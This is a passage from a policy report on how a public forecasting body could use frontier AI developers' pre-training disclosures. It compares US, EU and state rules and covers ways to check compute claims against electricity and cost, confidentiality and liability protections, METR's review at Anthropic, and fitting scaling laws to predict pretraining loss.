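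The last field, AI's share of the research, concerns how fast the developer's methods are changing. Post-training ends eight months after the filing date. Suppose eight months of improvements normally have the same effect as doubling compute. If AI has made research twice as fast, they will have the same effect as quadrupling it, and a forecast extrapolated from past years will be too low. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed disclosure of AI's role in developing new models. However, AI's effect on research speed is hard to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but may have little to do with speed, and a company's estimate of its own speed-up is partly guesswork. The developer should give both figures and explain its reasoning, and forecasters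 should treat the estimated speed-up as weak evidence.

Belfield's list of things to share before training omits small runs, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. If a developer will share only three fields, the body should ask for compute by stage, the small-run results and the reinforcement learning plan. With these, it could still make a reasonable general forecast, but it could not check the numbers and could predict very little about biology.

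### The abandoned American rule

The most demanding disclosure rule so far never took effect. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed it in September 2024 under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, would have required quarterly reports from any company that was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized.

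The rule would have required the developer of the example run to notify BIS by October 15, 2026, because the planned start falls within the following six months. The notice only had to identify the run. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, plus seven days for each round of clarification. The questions had to cover planned training activities, security, ownership of the model weights and safety test results. BIS could add others, so officials could have asked for all eight fields and had the answers by early December.

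They might not have asked, since BIS justified the rule by the needs of the defense industry, and most of its listed topics concern security and the testing of existing models. The quarterly timetable would also have let a company decide on a run in late January, start it in March, and not report it until April 15. Such a short lead time is unlikely for a run of this size, but quite possible for a big new round of reinforcement learning on an existing model.

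BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if all 15 qualified. That is very little work compared with a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS had already collected similar information in a mandatory survey in January 2024. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to demand reports from industry. A later administration could presumably revive the rule without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

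### The European notice

Article 52(1) of the EU's AI Act is the only rule now in force that regularly produces a document about a particular model before its training begins. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies should estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

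The notice must include the compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. For the example run, that would be "3.7 × 10^26 FLOP" and perhaps a page of explanation. The figure combines pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't distinguish between the two very different plans with that total.

The developer's explanation of its compute estimate may be more useful than the estimate itself. The guidelines offer two methods, one based on hardware (chips, time, peak speed and utilization) and one based on architecture (parameters and tokens). A developer that uses the hardware method will probably reveal its chips and dates, and one that uses the architecture method will probably reveal its model size and amount of data. An official who wants to check the plan needs both sets of details, but the developer has to use only one method and can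 choose which. The guidelines also accept an error of 30 percent either way, so a developer could estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, send no notice, and then use 1.17 × 10^25.

Only a developer that disputes its classification is expected to send benchmark forecasts and details of the architecture. The Commission might get the rest of the schedule through its general power to request information, but it is unclear whether that power covers a run that hasn't started. The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so a company may never send a notice for a model it intends to use only internally.

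The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and according to the guidelines it concerns the Act's documentation and risk-management duties rather than the notice. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to estimating when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, and to explaining their assumptions. Officials should want to read this estimate, which is a kind of developer's forecast. But it is about the company's progress in general, so it needn't mention a particular run, and the detailed report on a model is due only around the time the company puts that model on the market.

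### State laws and voluntary agreements in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It can cover a company as soon as the company starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the company doesn't have to tell the state that training has started, and its first report on the model isn't due until it releases the model to others. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary might mention the next model, but the law doesn't require it to.

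New York sets an earlier deadline for a much less useful form. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the required information as the company's names, addresses and major owners. The company renews the statement every two years or when its ownership changes, regardless of what it trains in between. However, the act lets a new state office issue regulations with "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use that power to ask for training plans, although developers would probably argue in court that legislators intended something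 narrower.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) groups it with New York's law as a descendant of SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies verify their claims. The Illinois law goes further on verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit might examine how a company plans its runs, but because it happens only once a year, it would be a poor way to learn about a specific run before it starts.

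The White House accord of September 29, 2026 does not require developers to disclose their training plans to anyone. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that some of the internal controls the accord calls for are meant to monitor a model's capabilities, and that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

In December the six signatories of the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline to finish anything. If a company lets its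 auditor see the training plan, the auditor could still confirm the figures for a forecasting body without the government holding the details. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord also leaves room for turning its steps into laws and regulations over time. That would be a natural time to add the training plan to the requirements.

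The federal government's testing agreements also start too late. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI evaluate their models before public release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements do give CAISI regular contact with the right people at five companies, so they are probably the best place to begin a voluntary trial of the disclosure schedule.

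Of these rules, only the BIS rule could have given a forecaster enough information, and only if officials had asked good questions. Among the rules in force, the EU notice reliably supplies one field and incidentally supplies parts of one or two others. From that notice alone, a forecaster could say little more than that the example run will probably produce one of the most capable models of 2027.

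### Checking the plan

A developer that wants to avoid a duty can understate its run, so officials need to check the plan against things that are harder to fake. The Commission's guidelines give the formula for the hardware method:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. For the example run, the calculation is

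100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

That matches the figure from parameters and tokens to within a few percent.

Electricity provides a third check. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100 generation. The cluster then draws 140 megawatts and uses about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. On these assumptions, one gigawatt-hour supports roughly 10^24 FLOP, so an official who knows the chip type can estimate the compute from the power bill. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the conversion has to be updated for them.

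Suppose the developer declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold in the California and New York laws, but does the full pretraining run anyway. It then has to understate at least one of the other numbers to match.

| Number the developer understates | What the declared plan implies | What happens in the real run |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 100,000 chips for 90 days at 12% of peak | Chips work at 40% of peak |
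| Duration | 140 megawatts for 26 days | 140 megawatts for 90 days |
| Chips | 29,000 chips drawing 41 megawatts for 90 days | 100,000 chips drawing 140 megawatts for 90 days |

A declared utilization of 12 percent would be suspicious because it would mean the company was wasting most of a very expensive cluster. The other two lies are plausible as declared, and officials would catch them only by watching the site. In every case the developer would also have to cut its declared tokens from 50 trillion to 15 trillion, or its parameters by the same proportion, or officials could detect the lie with the architecture method. Its small-run series and finished model would then both be too good for the declared plan. A consistent lie is possible, but many of the company's engineers would have to know about it or fail to notice.

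A company's easiest excuse is to claim that its chips were doing something else. It could admit to having 100,000 chips but say that 71,000 were serving customers, which looks much the same as training from outside the site. Belfield argued that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, because it would be too big to serve customers efficiently, and that satellite images often reveal such a cluster's power supply. The example cluster is only about a seventh of that size, so officials would need the logs that record which job ran on which chips.

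The check is also rough. Real runs might reasonably achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak, which puts the example run between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials would notice if a developer declared a third of the true figure, but would probably miss a plan that was 25 percent too low. Numerical precision can cause a larger error, so the schedule should state it. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the Commission's guidelines count both kinds equally. If the developer trained in 8-bit at the same utilization, the run would come to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP with no change in chips, dates or electricity.

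Several people have suggested ways to get independent evidence. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed that regulators set separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that each can expose errors or fraud in the other. At $2 per chip-hour, the real pretraining run costs $432 million and the 26-day version would cost $125 million, a gap that a finance department would find hard to hide from an auditor. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (2024), a response to the proposed reporting requirements, asked for a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a way for individual staff and third parties to report. The registry would expose a hidden cluster, but staff reports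 would be more useful against a false account of what a known cluster is doing, and the staff who run the jobs are almost the only people who could make them.

The BIS rule would have required companies to report any cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. The example cluster has a peak of exactly 10^20, so it would have fallen just outside that part of the rule. Thresholds for clusters should be set well below the size that officials care about.

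New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of the example run's projected pretraining cost. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but a false token count might not qualify as a statement about risk. A disclosure law would need its own offense of misreporting the plan, with a fine proportional to the run's cost.

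None of this tests the quality of the plan. A developer could report its compute exactly and still leave out a thousand network-security tasks it plans to use in reinforcement learning. Officials can check the list of tasks only against the company's internal records or, later, against the finished model.

### When the plan changes

Developers change their plans during a run. Suppose that after 40 days the developer of the example run adds another 50,000 chips and keeps the original end date. The guidelines say to apply the hardware formula to each period and add the results. The run then uses 11.5 million chip-days instead of 9 million, and pretraining compute rises by 28 percent, to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The increase is still within the EU's 30 percent margin for error. The guidelines on notification tell a developer below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute, but they don't set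 out a similar routine for a developer that has already notified.

A forecasting body needs its own rule for changes to the plan. A sensible one would require the developer to report, within about five working days, any change of more than 10 percent in compute or tokens, any change in architecture, and any new category of data or reinforcement learning task that bears on a capability threshold. Smaller changes hardly matter, because their effect will be smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. The body should keep every version of the plan with its date. Otherwise, if the model turns out stronger than forecast, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasters made a mistake or the developer trained a different model from the one in the plan they used.

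Developers also build several models from one pretraining run, by applying new rounds of reinforcement learning over many months. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that European law treats anything the original developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle, never as a new model. This rule doesn't work for forecasting, though it may be convenient for documentation. If the developer of the example run starts a second round of reinforcement learning in September 2027, the resulting model could cross a threshold that the July version did not reach, and no new notice would be due. The forecasting body should ask for a new schedule for every stage that uses more than, say, 5 percent of the pretraining compute, and make a separate forecast for each.

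SB 53 handles training stages better, at least in how it counts compute. It adds the operations used in the original run to those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that stops pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Outside companies can build on a model too. Orrick notes that under the guidelines another company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the developer of the example run released the model's weights, anyone could use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to improve the model before reaching that limit. That is twelve times the amount that triggers the systemic-risk rules for a new model. The original developer's plan could not include that work, so a forecast for an open-weight model should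 state how much outside improvement it assumes.

### Reusing earlier models

A developer can use an earlier model in the new run, and the compute figure may then badly understate what the new model can do. In the simplest case, the developer starts from the earlier model's weights. The guidelines count the earlier model's training compute in full, which seems right.

Generating training text with an earlier model can also take a lot of compute. Suppose a fifth of the example run's tokens came from an earlier model with 10^12 parameters, and the developer kept one sample in ten. The earlier model would have had to generate 10^14 tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this would add 2 × 10^26 FLOP, two-thirds as much as pretraining itself. Under the guidelines, the compute used for discarded samples counts too, unless the data is publicly accessible. But much of the work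 might take place months earlier at another site, where officials watching the main cluster would not see it.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count it, and they cite DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million without including the model they had distilled from. A regulator can reasonably use either method to decide who has to comply, but leaving out the teacher's compute is a serious mistake when predicting abilities, because the new model may be far better than its own compute would suggest.

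Casper and colleagues would exempt open models that a developer downloads from others, since anyone can use them. They suggest that the exemption not cover models the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then claim the exemption for it. Their definition of a developer also includes companies in formal partnership, so that partners can't split a run and each stay below the threshold.

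A forecasting body can avoid most of these disputes by asking which earlier models contributed to the new one separately from how much compute it will use. The developer would list every earlier model that supplied weights, text, grading or advice in training, with that model's own compute and test results. The forecast doesn't depend on whether a legal threshold counts these models. If the list shows that the teacher model has already completed half of the named network break-ins, the forecaster learns more about the new model from that result than from the total FLOP.

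## Keeping the developer's plans secret

A developer that fills in the disclosure schedule gives officials much of what a competitor would like to know about its next model. If it doesn't trust them to keep the plan secret, it will send as little as the law allows, and the forecast will be worse. Protecting the plan can also make the forecast worse, because most protections limit who can see the plan and how much of it they see.

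### Who would want the plan

Rivals would probably want the small-run results and the data mix most, since these reveal how good the developer's methods are and which data it values. Belfield points out that a company may own datasets its competitors don't know about, and that a rival could change its own plans to beat a release date it had learned. This information loses value quickly; a release date, for example, is worthless once the model is out. Ordinary law also deters rivals fairly well, because a company that uses stolen trade secrets risks paying large damages. The main danger is that an official will disclose the plans or take a job with a competitor.

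Lawsuits would not deter a foreign intelligence service, which would be more interested in the site, the security measures and the date on which the model weights become worth stealing. Anyone who read the plan for the example run would know that one named site will hold a fully pretrained model from May 30, 2027. Belfield would have a company tell the public only that its security is sufficient, and give the details to governments. A forecasting body can also keep the site's location from its own forecasters, who don't need it to predict a model's loss. A separate team could check the site and tell the forecasters only whether the chips and dates are genuine.

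A body that holds every developer's plans is also a target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

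A leak to the general public also reaches rivals and foreign states. Belfield raises the possibility that copyright owners might find evidence for a lawsuit in the description of the data. Investors might also trade on a forecast that a company's next model will disappoint. But the public has a fair claim to know that a dangerous model may be coming, so officials need rules about what to publish as well as ways to keep documents secure.

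### What the law protects

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask for a federal agency's records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A training plan should qualify easily if the forecasting body promises in writing to keep the plan private before receiving it.

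The official forecast is less protected from disclosure because officials write it themselves, so it isn't "obtained from a person". An agency can still black out passages that would reveal what the company submitted. A different exemption protects officials' internal deliberations, but it usually stops protecting a document once the agency adopts that document as the basis for a decision. If officials impose a legal duty because of a 30 percent forecast, they may have to release that figure. The act also doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

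In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets", including source code. Authorities may request "only data that is strictly necessary for the assessment of the risk", and must delete it "as soon as it is no longer needed". Deletion would make it harder for a forecasting body to learn by comparing old plans with the models they produced. To keep a plan, the body would have to show that improving later forecasts is part of the purpose for which it collected the plan. A separate EU law on access to documents protects commercial interests unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure", a test that Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act does not include.

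The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A convicted official loses the job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The statute applies to someone "being an officer or employee of the United States", so it may not cover former officials. Prosecutors could still charge them with stealing trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intended to benefit a foreign government. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is clearer, and binds EU officials to professional secrecy "even after their duties have ceased".

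### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A developer can also keep its documents on site and let forecasters read them there. Anthropic has tried this with outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, partly because compute and training information is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning. Six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

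The best evidence on how this works is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a passage of the assessment that lists what METR saw, including measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the developer's forecasts of a future model's results. This is close to what a forecasting body would ask for.

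Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

Anthropic could also redact anything in the assessment that wasn't already public. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

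Readers could still check a fair amount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public version showed that scores on a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It also showed that including other developers' models lowered this figure to 1.4, and that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the public version hadn't included scores for unreleased models, a reader could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

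The information readers couldn't check was mostly the explanation for the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. The material Anthropic removed included the evidence on bottlenecks, which would help someone judge whether the acceleration will last. This is the more serious loss for a forecaster, because a trend is only useful for prediction if its causes continue.

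Access to private material let METR correct the public record. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of its report but added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

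An earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed the whole review. Two reviews don't establish a pattern, but the difference between them is what one would expect if the most informative evidence is also the most secret.

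A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full assessment, and on December 4 the company refused. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from sharing it with Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Legislators would make the same demand of an official forecast based on secret plans, so the forecasting body should agree with them in advance on who may read the evidence, and where.

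Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives the strongest case against relying on private access. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that if evaluators publish only their overall judgment, nobody can tell the careful ones from the ones who are too friendly to the company. This matters less for forecasts, since testers can check them against the finished model. Cotra also argues that scientists outside the companies can't help set standards if they can't see the evidence. This applies fully to forecasts, because those scientists also need to see the evidence to improve a forecasting method.

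Forecasters who can read a company's data only on its premises can't combine it with another company's, or go back to it a year later to find out why they were wrong. The company might also log which files they open and work out what they doubt. Reading on the premises takes a lot of labor too. METR's assessment used about 28 person-weeks, so doing the same at six developers would take three or four person-years. A forecast of a single run is narrower and should take less time. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, a problem a public body wouldn't have if the law gave it a right of entry.

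### Small teams, later jobs and hidden inputs

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed letting only a few highly trusted officials see unredacted reports. They also suggested that officials and companies agree on a protocol like the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colors to show how widely recipients may share information about cyberattacks. A small team makes leaks less likely and easier to trace. But it also leaves fewer people to catch mistakes, and the few experts on a subject such as biological training data may not have the right clearance. The body can make up for some of the lost checking by publishing its method and letting outsiders try it on old models.

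Officials who know a developer's plans will be attractive recruits for AI companies. In September 2026 the science committee of the House of Commons (2026) objected that Matt Clifford had accepted a role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. The committee asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained. METR dealt with a milder conflict of interest during its assessment. A member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

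American law limits how former officials can lobby the government on matters they handled, but it doesn't generally stop them from joining a company whose rivals' secrets they know. A forecasting body could require officials to wait a year after last seeing a developer's plan before joining one of its rivals. The developer of the example run submits its plan eight months before the model is finished, so a year would cover most of the time in which the plan is useful to a rival. The rule would deter some good candidates, since people who can forecast a training run can usually earn much more by working on one, but paying officials during the wait would help.

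Cryptography makes it possible to compute a prediction without showing anyone the inputs. Take a made-up formula in which

predicted loss = 3.125 − 0.05 × log C,

where C is training compute and the logarithm is to base 10. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 0.05. For the example run, log C is about 26.5. The developer splits this into two random-looking numbers that add up to 26.5, say 91.2 and −64.7, and sends them to two separate organizations that have promised not to compare notes. Each multiplies its number by −0.05, which gives −4.56 and 3.235. The forecasting body adds both results to 3.125 and gets a predicted loss of 1.80, although neither organization has seen the compute figure.

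Real forecasts need more inputs and more complicated formulas, but fitting a curve to ten small runs takes so little computation that even a very inefficient cryptographic method would be practical. A secure enclave is a simpler option. It is a sealed-off part of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's operator, unless someone finds a flaw in the hardware.

The program accepts whatever the developer enters. It can automatically compare the two ways of calculating compute, but it can't detect that the data mix leaves out a suspicious category or find out from an engineer why the reinforcement learning plan is so vague. If the developer had to file a digital fingerprint of the inputs when entering them, an auditor could later compare the inputs with the company's records. This approach could work well for predicting loss, but it is much less suitable for predicting dangerous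 abilities, which requires more judgment.

### What a published forecast gives away

Anyone who knows the formula can work backward from the forecast to the developer's planned compute. If the body publishes a predicted loss of 1.80, a rival can calculate (3.125 − 1.80) ÷ 0.05 = 26.5, which means the planned compute is 10^26.5, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This works even if the forecast turns out to be wrong, because the rival only needs to know how the body got from the plan to the number. If the formula also reflects the quality of the developer's methods, a rival could estimate the compute from satellite images of the site and then work out how good the methods are, which is probably the more valuable secret.

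OpenAI voluntarily accepted a leak of this kind in November 2026, when it published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures "at a real cost to itself". Within two days, outsiders had fitted two straight lines to the values and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

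Competitors can't test their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they can't tell exactly how far ahead or behind they are. A loss figure also doesn't reveal the methods behind it. OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and the models already existed. A company willing to publish under those conditions might still object strongly to a government publishing the expected loss of its next model.

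The body can publish less than the exact number. The table uses the made-up formula and assumes that the rival knows it.

| What the body publishes | What a rival can infer about compute | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| A number: loss of 1.80 | 2.5 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP | A precise prediction to compare with the result |
| A band: loss from 1.775 to 1.825 | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | A rough idea of the model's strength |
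| A yes: loss below 1.85 | More than 3 × 10^25 FLOP | One fact, which may be the one that triggers a duty |
| Nothing | Nothing new | No warning |

A rival learns little more from the band than it could guess from the news. But bands and yes-or-no answers reveal more if the body publishes many of them. Answers for five different loss limits together give a fairly narrow band, and if an answer changes in the middle of a run, everyone can guess that the developer has changed its plan.

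Most of the public has little use for a loss figure. A forecast of abilities is more useful and reveals less about the developer's plans, since many different plans could lead to a 30 percent chance of completing half of the named network break-ins. It still reveals when the model is due, and an unusually high figure might suggest that the developer is training the model on network security. The best default is probably to publish a rougher forecast, such as a 20 to 40 percent chance by mid-2027, and give testers and network defenders the exact figure and date in confidence. If the forecast determines whether a legal duty applies, the body should also publish that result, because otherwise nobody outside could tell whether officials were applying the law evenly.

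Publishing nothing protects the developer's plan best, but it lets the forecasting body hide its bad forecasts. The body could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each forecast on the day it is finished, and the forecast itself six months after the model's release. Anyone could then confirm that the text hadn't changed. The fingerprinted text should include a long random string, because otherwise a rival who guessed the wording could fingerprint it with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

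### Forecasts as evidence in court

A developer's written forecast can be used as evidence against it. If the developer records a 30 percent chance of a dangerous ability and somebody later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can argue that the company foresaw the danger and went ahead. Shareholders could compare the forecast with what the company told investors. Exemption 4 doesn't prevent this, because it deals with requests from the public, and a court can still order a company or an agency to hand over documents for a lawsuit. Article 78 likewise preserves any duty to provide information under national criminal law.

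A company that expects its forecast to be used in court has a reason to understate the number or make the forecast too vague to be useful. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested protection from liability for this reason. They also warned that mandatory reporting can reduce the amount and quality of what companies share.

The US Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 could serve as a model. Under the act, companies can voluntarily tell the government about weak points in systems such as power grids. If a company does so in good faith, nobody may use the submission directly "in any civil action arising under Federal or State law" without the company's consent. Prosecutors can still use it in criminal cases, and officials can give it to Congress. The act covers only voluntary submissions, so a law that required developers to disclose training plans would need a similar clause of its own.

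However, that protection applies to the information as the company submitted it to the government. A plaintiff can still demand the company's own files, including any candid forecast on its servers. If legislators extended the protection to those files, developers would risk less by being candid, but people harmed by a model would lose evidence they might need. Companies might also send embarrassing documents to the forecasting body just to keep them from plaintiffs.

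A reasonable compromise would keep the developer's good-faith probability estimates, including the copies in its own files, out of civil suits. Courts could still obtain the facts in the plan, such as compute, data and test results. Candor matters most for the probabilities, because officials can check many of the facts in other ways. Deliberate lies should get no protection, and knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

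The official forecast also needs a rule against its use as evidence in civil actions for damages, like the one Congress passed for the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board. Without such a rule, developers would have a reason to fight every high forecast as if it were a finding of fault, and forecasters might start to write with a future trial in mind.

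## Predicting pretraining loss from the plan

The forecasting body can use the training plan to predict the pretraining loss, which is often the starting point for forecasts of abilities. The accuracy of this prediction is limited by the constants in the formula used to make it, and the best constants are in the developer's files.

### The formula

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

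L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel. Researchers call E the irreducible loss and any loss above it the reducible loss.

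A/N^a is the penalty for a limited number of parameters. A small model can't capture every pattern in the text, however long it trains. With an exponent of 0.35, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts this term by a little more than half. B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. The model learns from only a sample of text, in a limited number of steps.

The formula has no term for data quality, architecture or the engineers' skill. These all affect the constants, so a set of constants is valid only for one way of training and one held-out text. Even a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changes the constants, because loss is an average per token and longer tokens are harder to predict.

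### Fitting the formula with small runs

To find the constants, a developer searches by computer for the values that best fit the formula to the final losses of its small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They scored each candidate set of constants with the Huber loss, which penalizes large misses less heavily than squared error does, to keep a few odd runs from distorting the curve. They also started the search from many points, because such searches can settle on a poor answer.

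A developer that has already chosen its ratio of tokens to parameters can use a simpler formula with only compute in it. The example run has 50 tokens per parameter, so each of its ten small runs should too. The smallest, at 10^21 FLOP, would have about 1.8 billion parameters and 91 billion tokens. The largest, at 10^24 FLOP, would have 58 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. Suppose the loss falls from 2.45 to 1.95 across the series and the best fit is

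L = 1.70 + 0.10 × (C ÷ 3 × 10^26)^−0.16,

where C is pretraining compute. For the full run, the bracket equals 1 and the predicted loss is 1.80.

The full run is 300 times larger than the largest small run, so extrapolating to it magnifies small errors. If each small run's loss has a random error of 0.005, the prediction for the full run has a standard error of about 0.013. That would be accurate enough for almost any use, but the estimate assumes that the curve keeps the same shape up to the size of the full run.

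The best-known evidence that pretraining loss can be predicted this way is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the same kind of formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, and without using any results from it, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own codebase. The report's chart shows that the prediction almost exactly matched the actual loss. The example run needs a much shorter extrapolation than this one.

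It is still only one success, which OpenAI chose to publish, and the report doesn't give the size of the error. OpenAI also said it had put a lot of work into training methods that behave the same way at every size. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that estimates from small models are unreliable.

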